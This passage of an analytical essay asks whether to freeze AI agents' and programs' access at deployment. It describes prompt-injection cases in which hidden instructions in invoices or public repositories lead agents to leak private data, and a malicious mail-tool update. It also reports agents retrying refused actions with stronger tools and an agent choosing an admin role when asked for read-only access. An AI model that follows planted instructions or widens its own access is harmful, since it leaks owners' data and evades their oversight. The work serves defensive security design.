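| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

These results date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since. ChatGPT's connectors for Gmail and Google Calendar offered only actions for reading, but their permissions also allowed changing and deleting e-mails and calendar events. For Claude's file storage connector, the permission to change and delete files was optional, so users could have refused it. Both companies knew which actions their connectors offered when they chose the permissions, so they didn't need to predict what access the connectors would need.

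A freeze would have kept this excess in place, and the prospect of one might have led developers to pad their requests further.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa also cite a figure from Microsoft, which reported in March 2023 that accounts in its analysis of several cloud services had used only 1 percent of their permissions. Microsoft published the figure while announcing new identity-management features, so it had a commercial reason to stress the problem. The figure also measures how many permissions the accounts used, which is different from how many they needed.

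Some of the unused 99 percent of permissions were probably granted for convenience. If the office gives version A a ready-made policy with 200 database operations and the program uses two of them, it has used 1 percent of its permissions, and the office could safely remove most of the rest. But a permission to restore the ledger from a backup may also go unused for years, and the office would need it if the database failed. The percentage also counts every permission equally, even though an unused permission to delete the ledger could ruin the office and one to list table names adds little risk.

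The length of the observation period also matters, because after a month without use, the January permission looks the same as one that version A will never need. Yu and colleagues could identify stale permissions because their simulated jobs had a known list of steps, but the office would have to ask someone who knows the accounting calendar. Lack of use is a good reason to check whether a program needs a permission, but not to remove the permission automatically.

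### When the office can write the list

The premise that a program's access needs can be known at deployment holds best when the program's job is settled. It holds for Version A if somebody has gone through its code and its yearly calendar, and if the mail service can grant access to a single folder. Even then, the list of permissions can go out of date while the job stays the same, as it did for the developer whose app began to need a location permission to keep scanning for Bluetooth devices.

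The access an agent needs can also be known at deployment. Version B has a single standing instruction, so it needs the same two permissions as version A. Those permissions are enough whichever messages the model opens and in whatever order, even though nobody can predict either. When the office adds payment reminders, the forecast of needed access fails for both versions, although with version B people may not notice that they have assigned a new job.

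An assistant that accepts any instruction from the staff has no fixed set of tasks. If the office gives it a short list of permissions, it will repeatedly be denied access, and a list long enough to prevent this would give it almost as much access as the bookkeeper has. The office can still say with some confidence what the assistant should never touch, such as the payroll folder, but that only sets an upper limit on its access and doesn't establish what it needs.

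## What fixed permissions do not prevent

Suppose the office has written exactly the right list of permissions for version A and frozen it. The argument's fifth premise, that the freeze now holds the program to the access the office approved, is true of the program's permissions but not necessarily of its authority, which is what the office cares about. As Miller and Shapiro pointed out, authority also depends on how programs behave, so version A's authority can grow while its permissions stay the same. Its authority may also have been wider from the start than anyone realised.

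Let $A$ be the frozen permissions, $b$ the way the program behaves, and $s$ the state of its surroundings, including the contents of its folders and the other programs that act on its output. If $R$ is the set of outcomes the program could bring about, then

$$R(A,b,s)\;\subseteq\;\bigcup_{b'}R(A,b',s)$$

The left side covers the program's current behavior, while the right side covers every way it could behave, including under an attacker's control, and so includes the worst case. A freeze fixes only $A$. New code changes $b$, which can bring the program closer to the worst case, and a change in $s$ can make the worst case more severe.

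### An update that needs no new permission

npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code, carried a package called postmark-mcp that let AI agents send e-mail through Postmark, a service that sends e-mail for other companies' software. The "mcp" in the name stands for Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Fifteen versions of the package worked as advertised, but the next one, 1.0.16, sent a blind copy of every e-mail to an outside address. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives its release date as 17 September 2025.

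Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and that the publisher was impersonating it. The security company Koi, which discovered the change, reports that the publisher had copied Postmark's public code and that the only change in version 1.0.16 was one added line.

The update needed no new permission. The tool already needed permission to send mail to do its job, and a blind copy is just another recipient. Each request to the mail service used a valid credential for an operation that the credential allowed.

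Nobody has established how many messages leaked. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and guessed that about 300 organisations were losing between 3,000 and 15,000 e-mails a day. ThaiCERT gives a total of just over 1,600 downloads, which is hard to reconcile with 1,500 a week unless nearly all happened in about one week. Koi also sells a product that blocks such packages, so its estimate deserves some caution.

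An office could have avoided the theft by tying the mail credential to the exact version it had approved. Version 1.0.16 would then have had no access until somebody approved it. A reviewer comparing it with the previous version would have found a single new line, which added a recipient to every message. That review would have been unusually easy, since a malicious line is much harder to spot among thousands of changes. An office that first installed the package at version 1.0.16 would have had no approved version to compare it with.

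A narrower permission might have stopped the blind copy even without a review. Permission to send mail usually means permission to send it to anyone. If an agent only sends payment reminders, the office knows the possible recipients in advance, and a mail service that could limit the agent to clients' addresses would have rejected the copy. A harmful update could still have sent every client a reminder with the wrong bank details, because the agent would be allowed to send reminders to those addresses.

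### Old keys that gained access to Gemini

A program's access can also grow while its code and recorded settings stay the same. Google gives developers API keys, strings that a program sends with its requests so that Google knows which project to bill. For years Google told developers that these keys were not secrets, and its instructions for adding a map to a website had them paste the key into the page, where any visitor could read it.

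Unless the developer restricted it, a Google API key worked with every service enabled in its project. *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, by Leon, a researcher at Truffle Security, reports that when somebody later enabled the API for Gemini, Google's AI model, a key already on a website for maps began to work for Gemini too. Google did not warn the developer. Anyone who had copied the key from the website could read files that the project's owner had uploaded to Gemini and run up charges on the owner's account.

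Leon found 2,863 such keys in an archive of public web pages from November 2025. One was on the website of a Google product and had been there since at least February 2023, before the Gemini interface existed. Google first replied that the behaviour was intended. It reclassified the report as a bug a week later, after Leon's team sent examples from Google's own sites.

The extent of the harm is less clear. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) reported that nobody knew whether attackers had used the flaw. It also quoted a Reddit user who claimed a stolen key had led to $82,314 in charges over two days, up from a usual $180 a month. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) adds a developer's report of a million-dollar bill. These accounts come from the victims, and some of the keys may have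 been created for Gemini and then stolen without any use of the flaw.

Each key's setting stayed "unrestricted", but the key gained several permissions, counted by operation and resource, on the day somebody enabled Gemini for the project. That person probably never thought about the key on the website. Freezing the list of services the key could reach would have prevented the problem, but freezing the key's setting would not have.

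The remedy is therefore to name the services a key can use. Developers could already restrict a key to Maps, and such a key never worked with Gemini. The fault was the default, which included services Google had not yet launched. According to Google's notice to developers, the Gemini interface stopped accepting unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026. Google's documentation announced that the interface would reject all keys of the old type in September.

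Naming the resource works less well for version A's Invoices folder, because new messages arrive every night and a list that named each one would need a new approval for every invoice. If the permission names only the folder, an edited mail rule could still deliver payslips there. In effect, anyone who can put files in a folder can widen the access of every program that reads it. The office can reduce this risk by treating the mail rule as part of what it approved, so that changing the rule requires the same decision as changing the permissions.

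### Permitted actions that combine

Checks on individual requests can miss harm that comes from a series of them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a sequence of tool calls that are each authorised but whose combined effect goes beyond what the agent's owner intended to authorise. Suppose version B can read invoices, look up clients' addresses and send mail. It needs all three permissions for the payment reminders, but it could also use them to send one client's invoices to another.

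Despite the name, this differs from privilege escalation in the usual sense because it requires no software flaw. It is also hard to detect automatically, because Chu's definition depends on what the owner intended, which a list of permissions does not record. Chu also discusses agents that collect additional access as they work. A freeze can stop an agent from gaining new permissions, but it does not limit how the agent combines those it already has.

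An agent is especially dangerous when it has access to private data, reads content from outsiders and can send information out. An outsider can then plant an instruction that makes it send out the private data. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a report of such a case on GitHub, in which a malicious instruction in a public project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish their contents. The user's credential covered every project the user could reach. The attack would have failed with a credential that could read only the one public project.

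This kind of theft requires an agent to have access to private data, read outside content through which an outsider can steer it, and have a way to send the data out. Even permission to edit a public web page lets an agent send data out. An organisation can therefore forbid any agent to have all three capabilities at once, even if it would approve each of them separately.

Version B has two of the three from its first night, because clients' invoices are confidential and outsiders write them. Permission to send reminders would add the third, and a freeze would make the office consider that permission before granting it. If version B runs under the bookkeeper's login, it already has all three, and a freeze leaves them in place.

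*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a similar weakness in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attack known as EchoLeak could extract data that Copilot was working with by using access Copilot already had. Attacks of this kind do not have to overcome a model's training to refuse harmful requests, because each step can look like ordinary work.

These attacks follow the pattern of Hardy's confused deputy, with version B as the compiler and the supplier as the customer. One remedy for the compiler's problem is to pass a program the opened file instead of its name, as in Miller and Shapiro's cat example, so that a request can use only the access that comes with it. This is hard to do for an instruction hidden in an invoice, because the text comes with no access of its own and the agent follows it using the office's access.

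Chu attributes all the surveyed attacks on agents' tools to a related problem, which is that agents add their tools' output to the material they plan from without marking it as less trustworthy than the user's instructions. Chu was the only person to classify the surveyed papers, and an explanation broad enough to fit every attack may not help much in stopping a particular one.

*Conflux* (2026) proposes a stricter test. It asks whether everyone who influenced an action had permission for it. If $I(a)$ is the set of people and programs that influenced action $a$, and $P_t(u,a)$ means that $u$ has permission for that action at time $t$, then

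$$a \text{ escalates privilege} \iff \exists\,u\in I(a)\text{ such that }\neg P_t(u,a)$$

At Tymshare, the customer influenced the write to the billing file but had no permission for it, so a system that enforced this test would have blocked the write. It would also stop version B from forwarding messages at a supplier's request. The test has the considerable advantage of not relying on the model to tell instructions from data.

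But a supplier also influences the ledger row that records the invoice, and suppliers have no permission to add rows. Taken literally, the test would stop version B from doing its job. The office would first have to give each supplier a limited right to cause entries for its own invoices. It would also need a reliable record of who influenced what, which is hard to keep once a model has read fifty messages and may be drawing on any of them.

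### Permissions that cover nearly everything

A shell is a program that runs typed commands, and an interpreter runs code written in a language such as Python. An agent that can run either one can read and change files, start other programs and contact other computers, up to the limits of the account it runs under. The access matrix might show all this as a single entry, "shell: run". Freezing that entry does very little to restrict what the agent can do, because the agent can still write and run new programs.

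Rules that look narrow can still permit broad access. If a developer allows a coding agent to run only the command that tests a project, the agent can still run any code it puts in a test, because tests are programs and writing them is part of its job.

Many users of coding agents have granted permissions of this general kind. *From Approval to Abuse* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that, in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had set up a rule allowing commands in Bash, a common shell. The figure does not measure how broad the rules were, since a rule that lets the agent list the files in one folder counts the same as one that allows every command.

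The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives a hypothetical example with files instead of commands. A company wants an agent to install software patches, so it lets the agent write almost anywhere on its computers. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions cover both. The employee has used it as a confused deputy to delete records he could not have deleted himself.

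The company could have excluded the logs from its list of permitted files, even if patches can touch almost any other file. The guidance recommends isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

For a shell, it is more useful to limit what the commands can reach. On Linux, a developer could use Landlock to confine the shell, and everything it starts, to one project folder. The agent could then run any command, but most of the computer would be out of its reach. An approver can understand a list of folders and network ports, and a freeze can keep that list from changing. The agent could still delete the whole project, so the developer would want a backup elsewhere.

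### Approvals that go stale

Permissions that are right at deployment can be wrong two years later. In another scenario from the guidance, an organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers, with broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts. It evaluates the permissions "only at initial deployment". Over time, other agents come to rely on this agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because they record actions by a trusted agent.

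The organisation is a hypothetical example that the guidance uses to illustrate a risk, so it is not evidence of how often such things happen. The example also combines several failures. The agent's access was too broad on the first day, and a later review might or might not have corrected that. Its authority then grew because other agents began to trust it, just as version A's authority grew when the office connected a payment service to the ledger. A useful review would therefore also cover who now acts on the agent's output.

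The guidance also warns about systems that check permissions once at start-up and then reuse the answer, because an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision. In its customer-support scenario, an attacker takes over the agent's scheduling component. The agent still relies on stored approvals, so the attacker can reach account functions that should require a check on every request. The guidance recommends confirming identity and permission at each request.

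That is an objection to checking only once, not to having a fixed limit. A mail service can check every request from version A against the same list for ten years. Conversely, a company could change an agent's permissions every hour and still let the agent use an approval from the previous day.

Repeated checks also protect less than they seem to when the list of permissions is wrong. If the scheduling component's permissions still cover the account functions, a check on every request to those functions will allow every one. A later check will have a different result only if something relevant has changed, such as an administrator withdrawing the access, or if the check also considers who is behind the request.

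The objection does count against fixed permissions that cannot be removed. If the organisation finds in the second year that the purchasing agent no longer needs the contracts, it should be able to remove that access the same day. A ceiling allows this, as does any arrangement that forbids only widening access. The guidance recommends both continuous checks and hard constraints that agents cannot override, so the agencies behind it evidently see no conflict between the two.

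Another complaint about static permission checks is that they often miss the context of a decision. This applies to any list of permissions, whether fixed or changing. For example, the purchasing agent could use its permission to approve payments to pay a forged invoice. A limit on the amount would reduce the loss, but somebody would still have to check the invoice.

### What a freeze still guarantees

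With $A$ fixed, new code cannot go beyond the worst case the original permissions allowed. If an office had given postmark-mcp only a credential for sending mail, the package could have exposed every message sent through it, but not the ledger or the payroll folder, provided the office had also limited what the package could reach on the computer where it ran. The approver could in principle have worked out that worst case on the first day by asking what a dishonest program could do with the same access.

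The guarantee against combined actions is similar. The agent can combine its permitted actions in any order, but it cannot add a new kind of action. If version B has no permission to send mail and no other way to get information out, the hidden instruction in the supplier's invoice fails however persuasive it is. For an agent with a shell, the guarantee depends on the limits on the account or folder in which the shell runs, and the freeze guarantees almost nothing if that account can reach everything.

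When a program's surroundings change, what a freeze guarantees depends on how the office described the access. A key frozen to Maps still cannot call Gemini, but a key frozen as "unrestricted" can call any service the project later enables. Version A can read any file added to the Invoices folder but cannot open the folder next to it. In the purchasing scenario, a freeze would have kept the agent from gaining direct access to a fourth system, such as payroll, but it would not have prevented the harm done through the three systems the agent could already use, or through the other agents that had come to trust it.

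## What freezing access costs

The last premise of the argument for freezing access is that a new deployment decision is less of a burden than the harm it avoids. A program's code can still be repaired while its access is frozen. The office can repair a security flaw in version A, for example, and leave its two permissions as they are. The common worry that software needs constant repair, and soon becomes unsafe without it, is therefore mostly an objection to freezing code.

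Some repairs do need more access. Under a freeze, the developer whose app had to request location access to keep scanning for Bluetooth devices could not have restored that feature without a new decision to expand the app's access. How much a freeze hinders ordinary maintenance therefore depends on how often such repairs are needed.

### How often updates need new permissions

*Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (Ferreira, Jia and colleagues, 2021) estimated this for npm, the JavaScript registry that carried postmark-mcp. Node.js, the software that runs these packages outside a web browser, normally gives every package all the access of the application that uses it, so even a package that only adds spaces to text can read files and contact other computers.

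Their system gives each package its own permissions. There are four: "network", "filesystem", "process" (for starting and controlling other programs) and "all". A package needs "all" if it uses language features that could get around the other three limits, such as running a piece of text as code. The system works like this:

1. The developer of a package declares which permissions it needs.
2. A package can load another only if it has at least the same permissions, so it can't get network access by loading a helper that has it.
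3. When a package tries to load something, a modified version of Node.js compares the two lists and refuses if the loading package lacks a permission.
4. Node.js also rewrites each package as it loads, adding checks wherever the code might reach the loader by a back route. It skips this step for packages that have "all".
5. If an update requests more permissions, the package manager doesn't install it automatically. The developer who uses the package has to accept the new list first.

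Because of the fifth step, this freezes the program's access but still allows its code to change. The checks slowed twenty command-line applications by 0.2 percent on average.

Ferreira and colleagues estimated how often the fifth step would interrupt anyone. They studied the 100 npm packages that other packages relied on most, and replayed the 2018 updates to all of those packages' own dependencies. Only 27 of the 5,042 updates (0.5 percent) needed more permissions than the version before. Each of the 100 packages received an average of 66 dependency updates that year, so at this rate its maintainer would face a decision about new permissions roughly once every three years. Phone apps' permissions change more often, but Taylor and Martinovic found that 78.9 percent of the apps updated in a three-month period kept the same number of dangerous permissions.

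The 0.5 percent figure is probably too low for other systems. A third of the updates were to packages that already had "all" and so could not gain more permissions. Without them, the share rises to about 0.8 percent. Ferreira and colleagues also used a program to infer permissions instead of asking developers to declare them. When they checked 30 packages by hand, they found that the program had assigned "all" unnecessarily to seven, which could hide some increases.

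The permissions are also very broad. "Network" covers every computer on the internet, so an update that starts sending data to a new company needs no new permission. Naming each server in the list would offer more protection, but more updates would need a decision. The office's permissions for version A are much narrower than npm's four, so the office should expect to review a larger share of updates.

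Even these broad permissions would have stopped some real attacks. Ferreira and colleagues took three malicious npm releases and gave each the permissions of the last harmless version. All three attacks failed because the harmless versions had needed no permissions. The same system would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which needed network access to work.

Increases are rare, but a single one can require decisions from hundreds of people. If an update to a widely used package adds network access, every package and application that loads it needs network access too. In the whole registry, 58.7 percent of packages needed the "all" permission, and well over half of those needed it only because of another package they relied on.

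### Security updates under EU law

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities in the hardware and software they supply commercially in the EU, without delay and normally free of charge. Where appropriate, products must install security updates automatically by default and let users postpone them or opt out. Manufacturers must keep fixing vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is 15 million euros or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

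The Act's main obligations do not begin until 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (2026). Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. A product on the market before the December 2027 date comes under the main obligations only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards.

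Freezing a program's access is mostly compatible with these obligations, but making its code unchangeable is not. The Act requires manufacturers to supply security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible, so that nobody has to accept new features to get a repair. A customer who wants to keep a program's access fixed needs that separation.

A conflict can still arise when a repair needs a new permission, for example to contact a server that lists stolen keys. Under a freeze, the repair waits until someone approves the permission. The Act seems to leave room for this, since its preamble says that users should be able to approve installing a security update as a final step. It also exempts some products from automatic updates, including those in industrial networks where an update could interrupt operations. The manufacturer must supply the repair promptly, but can do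 so while the customer decides about the permission. An organisation that ties access to a hash of the code has a bigger problem, because even a one-line repair has no access until someone approves it.

Customers who refuse a new version may also stop receiving repairs. If a manufacturer releases a substantially modified version, the Act lets it limit security updates to that version, provided that customers can switch without paying for the new version or for changes to their equipment or other software. If an accounting program's new version requires access to the user's contacts, an office that keeps the old version to avoid granting that access may have to run a program with known flaws.

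The Act's nearest equivalent to a new deployment is a "substantial modification". An update qualifies if it changes the product's intended purpose in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, or if it increases the security risk. A repair that only reduces risk does not qualify. After a substantial modification, the manufacturer has to verify again that the product complies, because the law treats it as newly placed on the market, according to the law firm Linklaters.

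This test depends on risk, so it can apply even when no permission has changed. The Act's example is an application that gains a new place for users to enter data. That could be a substantial modification because attackers can use the new input, even if the application needs no further access. The Commission published non-binding guidance on substantial modifications in July 2026. According to Linklaters, an earlier draft suggested asking whether an update creates new ways to attack the product or materially changes existing ones. A manufacturer could use the same review to decide whether the product's permissions still make sense.

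The Act probably doesn't cover Version A, because the office wrote it for its own use and doesn't supply it to anyone. The office still has the same practical reason to install repairs quickly.

### Contracts that nobody can change

Blockchain contracts show what happens when code is fixed. Ethereum is a network of computers that keeps a shared record of payments in a currency called ether. It also runs programs, called smart contracts, that can hold ether and pay it out. By default, nobody can change a contract's code once it is on the network, not even its author. Users can therefore read the rules and rely on them not to change.

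In 2017 the company Parity offered wallets that could require several owners to approve a payment. Each wallet was a small contract that relied on a shared library contract for most of its work. Parity had never run the library's set-up function. On 6 November a user ran it, became the library's owner, and then called a function that deleted the library. The user said this was an accident. The wallets that depended on the library stopped working, with more than 500,000 ether inside, then worth about $150 million.

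Nobody's permissions had changed. Each wallet still recorded its owners and how many of them had to approve a payment, but the library code that acted on those records was gone. Parity could not direct the wallets to a replacement because the library's address was part of their fixed code. If the permissions had been fixed but the address could be changed, Parity could have supplied a new library and the owners could have withdrawn their money.

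Many developers now make contracts upgradeable by splitting them in two. One contract, the proxy, holds the money and passes each request to a second contract, which contains the code for handling it. The proxy stores the second contract's address, and an administrator can replace that address. This lets a developer fix a bug without moving the money.

It also brings back the risk that fixed code was supposed to remove. Anyone who steals the administrator's key can replace the code with a version that sends them all the money, and a dishonest administrator can do the same. Because the code can change, a user who has studied the current version knows little about what the contract will do next month.

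An upgradeable contract of this kind combines changeable code with access to all the money. A safer design would cap that access in a part of the contract that nobody can change, for example by setting a maximum payment per day. The developer could still repair everything else, and a malicious upgrade could take only one day's allowance before the owners had a chance to react.

### Waiting for a new function

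A freeze does the most harm when people want a program to do something new. If the bookkeeping office wants version A to send payment reminders and the approval takes two weeks, some clients will pay late in the meantime. Most of the harm falls on the people who are waiting, so an office that counts only the reviewer's time, which may be just an hour, will underestimate it.

Sometimes the program fails halfway through a job instead. Suppose an update makes version A e-mail each supplier a confirmation after entering an invoice, and nobody notices that this needs permission to send mail. Version A enters the first invoice, fails to send the confirmation and stops. If it starts over the next night, it may enter that invoice twice. The office can avoid this if somebody writes code to check all the program's permissions before the program changes anything.

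An agent may keep trying after it is refused access. It might switch to a more powerful tool, as the agents Yang and colleagues tested often did after temporary failures. It might also log in with a password it has found, which freezing its own account's access won't prevent. Refusing access is therefore safer if the office has also removed these alternatives, which takes extra work.

### Emergencies

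In some workplaces, waiting for access can be dangerous. Hospitals can't predict which doctor will need which patient's record, so many let staff override the normal limits and record each override. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on such overrides. They concluded that the overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions.

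This result may mean that the normal permissions were too narrow for the work, in which case a strict freeze would have kept staff from records they needed to treat patients. It may also mean that the override was so convenient that staff used it without much reason, so the limits gave patients little protection. Both could be true in different wards, and to tell them apart a hospital would need to know why staff opened each record.

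Frequent overrides also make abuse harder to find. Røstad and Edsberg say hospitals should limit and audit exceptional access because it increases the threat to patients' privacy. A reviewer can investigate five unusual accesses a week, but among five hundred would probably miss the one employee who looked up a neighbour's illness.

The study is about people, and programs have different emergencies. The ledger database might fail on the last day of a tax quarter, leaving version A needing to write to a backup database it has no permission to use. If the only person who can approve this is on holiday, the invoices wait. The office may want a way to grant emergency access, but the program should not be able to grant it to itself. If version B could declare an emergency, a supplier could hide a sentence in an invoice claiming that there was one.

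### Requesting too much at the start

When adding a permission later is expensive, people have a reason to request it early. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an app will eventually need calendar access, and that adding it then would cost $700 in reviews and delays. Leaving it out of the first request has an expected cost of $70. If including it now costs less than that, the developer saves money by doing so. The developer hardly considers the risk from the unused permission, because users bear most of it.

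A freeze could therefore encourage people to grant too much access at deployment, and it would then keep that excess in place. App stores provide some evidence of this behaviour, but it is thin. Besides the padded first releases that Calciati and colleagues reported, Taylor and Martinovic mention earlier work by Vidas and colleagues, who list expected future use and simple misunderstanding among the reasons developers request too many permissions. Vidas and colleagues also found that more than 4 percent of 34,000 free apps listed the same permission twice. A duplicate gives an app no extra access, so this is evidence of carelessness, not planning.

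None of these findings shows how much padding a stricter rule would cause. A better test would compare the permissions that similar apps first request in two stores, one of which makes later additions much harder. Researchers could also study what happened after 2015, when Android began asking users about permissions while an app was running. If fear of update prompts had caused much of the padding, first releases should have requested fewer permissions after that change, controlling for other changes in the apps.

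Padding may be less of a problem where the people who install software understand it. Ferreira and colleagues expect this of npm, because its users are programmers who would be suspicious if a package for filling in text templates requested network access. They also expect less pressure from advertising, which accounts for many of the permissions that phone apps request. These predictions are reasonable, but Ferreira and colleagues could not test them because nobody had used their system in practice.

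### A break-even example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that without a freeze there is a 2 percent chance each year that someone misuses access a program gained after deployment, and that this would add $500,000 to the office's losses. The expected loss is $10,000 a year. If a freeze would prevent all of that loss but require a $400 review of each request for more access, it would save money as long as there were fewer than 25 requests a year.

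In general, let $p$ be the yearly chance of misuse, $L$ the extra loss, $q$ the share of the expected loss that the freeze prevents, $c$ the cost of a review and $w$ the cost of waiting for it. The number of requests a year at which the freeze breaks even is

$$n^*=\frac{q\,p\,L}{c+w}$$

The table starts from the first example and changes the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Loss avoided per year | Cost per request | Break-even requests per year |
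|---|---|---|---|
| First example | $10,000 | $400 | 25 |
| Chance of misuse is 0.5 percent | $2,500 | $400 | about 6 |
| Waiting costs $300 per request | $10,000 | $700 | about 14 |
| Waiting costs $300, and the freeze prevents half the loss | $5,000 | $700 | about 7 |

The last row is more realistic than the first, because reviewers will approve some requests that later lead to harm. Padding would lower the break-even point further, since a freeze can't prevent misuse of access granted at deployment.

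With two requests a year, version A would be worth freezing in every row of the table. An assistant that takes on a new kind of task each working day might make 250 requests a year. At $400 each, the reviews alone would cost $100,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $10,000. The freeze would save money only if each review cost less than $40, including the wait, so cheaper ways of approving access matter far more for the assistant than for version A.

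The calculation treats a 2 percent chance of losing $500,000 as equal to a certain loss of $10,000. An office that would go bankrupt if it lost $500,000 has good reason to pay more than $10,000 a year to avoid that risk.

Of these inputs, researchers have measured only how often programs request more access, mainly for phone apps and npm packages. An office can find out from its own records what a review costs and how long people wait. Nobody seems to have measured how often attackers or faulty programs misuse access added after deployment, rather than access granted at the start. There are also no good figures for how much of that harm a freeze prevents, or how much extra access people request because they expect a freeze. If $p$ could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1 and 5 percent, the break-even point in the first example could be from about 1 to about 62 requests a year. Only programs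 whose access needs almost never change, or change almost daily, are clearly below or above that point.

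## Ways to let access change under control

A general assistant requests new access too often to justify a $400 review each time, according to the break-even calculation. But without any review, its access grows unchecked. Several designs make controlled change cheaper by asking people for approval less often, letting software decide, or settling some decisions in advance.

| Design | What stays fixed | What can change | Who decides to widen access |
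|---|---|---|---|
| Re-approval on update | The permission list, until an update asks for more | The code | The user or an administrator |
| Expiry | The end date of each grant | Access ends by itself and returns on renewal | Whoever renews the grant |
| Narrowing by default | The rule that access never widens silently | Access, at any step of a task | An approver, human or automatic |
| Learned approver | The rule that access ends with the task | Access to each file, on request | A model that has studied the user's past choices |
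| Changes agreed in advance | The plan and its tests | Whatever the plan lists | The original approver, beforehand |
| Elastic least privilege | A ceiling on combinations of access | Temporary access, within a budget | Software, or the owner if the budget is too small |

### Asking again when an update wants more

Google's Chrome browser uses re-approval for extensions, small programs that add functions to it. If an update requests a permission that calls for a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the permission. Other updates install automatically. Ferreira and colleagues built the same system for npm and estimated that it would rarely interrupt anyone.

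An update that needs no new permission passes unexamined, as the malicious version of postmark-mcp did. When an update does need new permissions, the request also comes at a bad time, because the user must accept the longer list or lose an extension that worked yesterday. An administrator who wants an error message to go away faces similar pressure to grant access.

A company reviewing updates has more time, but it first has to find out what new things an update can do, and most programming languages don't make packages declare that. Google's Capslock works this out for packages written in Go. It follows the functions a package calls, including those in other packages, until it reaches the ones that open files, use the network or start programs. A reviewer can compare the results for two versions and hold back any update with a new capability. If version A were written in Go and an update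 gave its library for reading PDF invoices access to the network, the office would have reason to investigate.

Capslock reports broad categories and enforces nothing. It would not flag a mail library that began copying messages to a stranger, because that library already used the network. It also reveals little about version B, whose behaviour can change with its model while the code around the model stays the same.

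### How much a person's approval is worth

Re-approval works only if somebody considers the request. Parkinson and colleagues expect users to approve broad increases in an agent's access just to make progress, and cite a report that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts. The figure comes from Anthropic's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), which doesn't give the number of users, the period or the method. Anthropic put the rate at 97 percent that August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

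Neither figure shows that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer approves 97 percent of all commands. Judging how careful users are requires knowing how many of the dangerous commands they catch.

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. It paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier model judges the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent.

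That decline is fairly direct evidence that people judge later additions less carefully, although the decisions were minutes apart and concerned single commands. But the testers missed about 83 percent even early on. If people are no more careful when they deploy a program, fixing its access at that point will preserve a bad list of permissions.

The study has weaknesses. Anthropic was evaluating its own product and published the results while making auto mode the default. The testers had none of their own files at stake, though they knew they were being evaluated, which would normally make people more careful.

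A single approval becomes a lasting permission when a user tells the agent not to ask again. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have done this for shell commands or have switched the prompts off. The company also reports that 49.5 percent of command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands. About 5 percent allow every command, and another 43 percent allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Almost all the rules are broad if these are shares of all command-line users, and about half are if they are shares of those who wrote rules. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The prompts probably contribute to scope creep here, because people who tire of them can stop them by granting a standing permission.

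Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. People can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design, but the difference still suggests that they think harder about a whole piece of work than about one more command in a long series. That is a reason to ask users for approval rarely, and to ask about something they can judge.

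The classifier can also approve actions in place of the approver. In Anthropic's March tests it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it had the 17 percent miss rate mentioned earlier. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks for a proposed code change to be cleaned up has not given permission to overwrite the project's history. The company says the classifier should not replace careful human review of critical systems.

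Auto mode can also stop an agent from obtaining too much access. Anthropic describes a case in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

### Permissions that expire

Unlike an ordinary permission, a lease expires unless somebody renews it. Leases can therefore remove stale access, which re-approval on update leaves in place. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, one-step leases removed all stale access.

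Android permissions can expire in several ways. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges*, a survey by Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur of research from 2010 to 2022, lists one-time permissions and permissions that apply only while an app is in use. Since Android 11, the system has also removed dangerous permissions from apps that the user has not opened for a few months. Because removal depends on whether the user opens the app, a weather app checked daily can keep a contacts permission it last used two years ago. An app that works in the background could lose access it still needs, although users can exempt it.

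Online services can issue leases too. Parkinson and colleagues note that GitHub can give an app a credential that works for one hour and only for named projects. A shorter lease requires either a way to cancel the credential early or a separate program between the app and GitHub.

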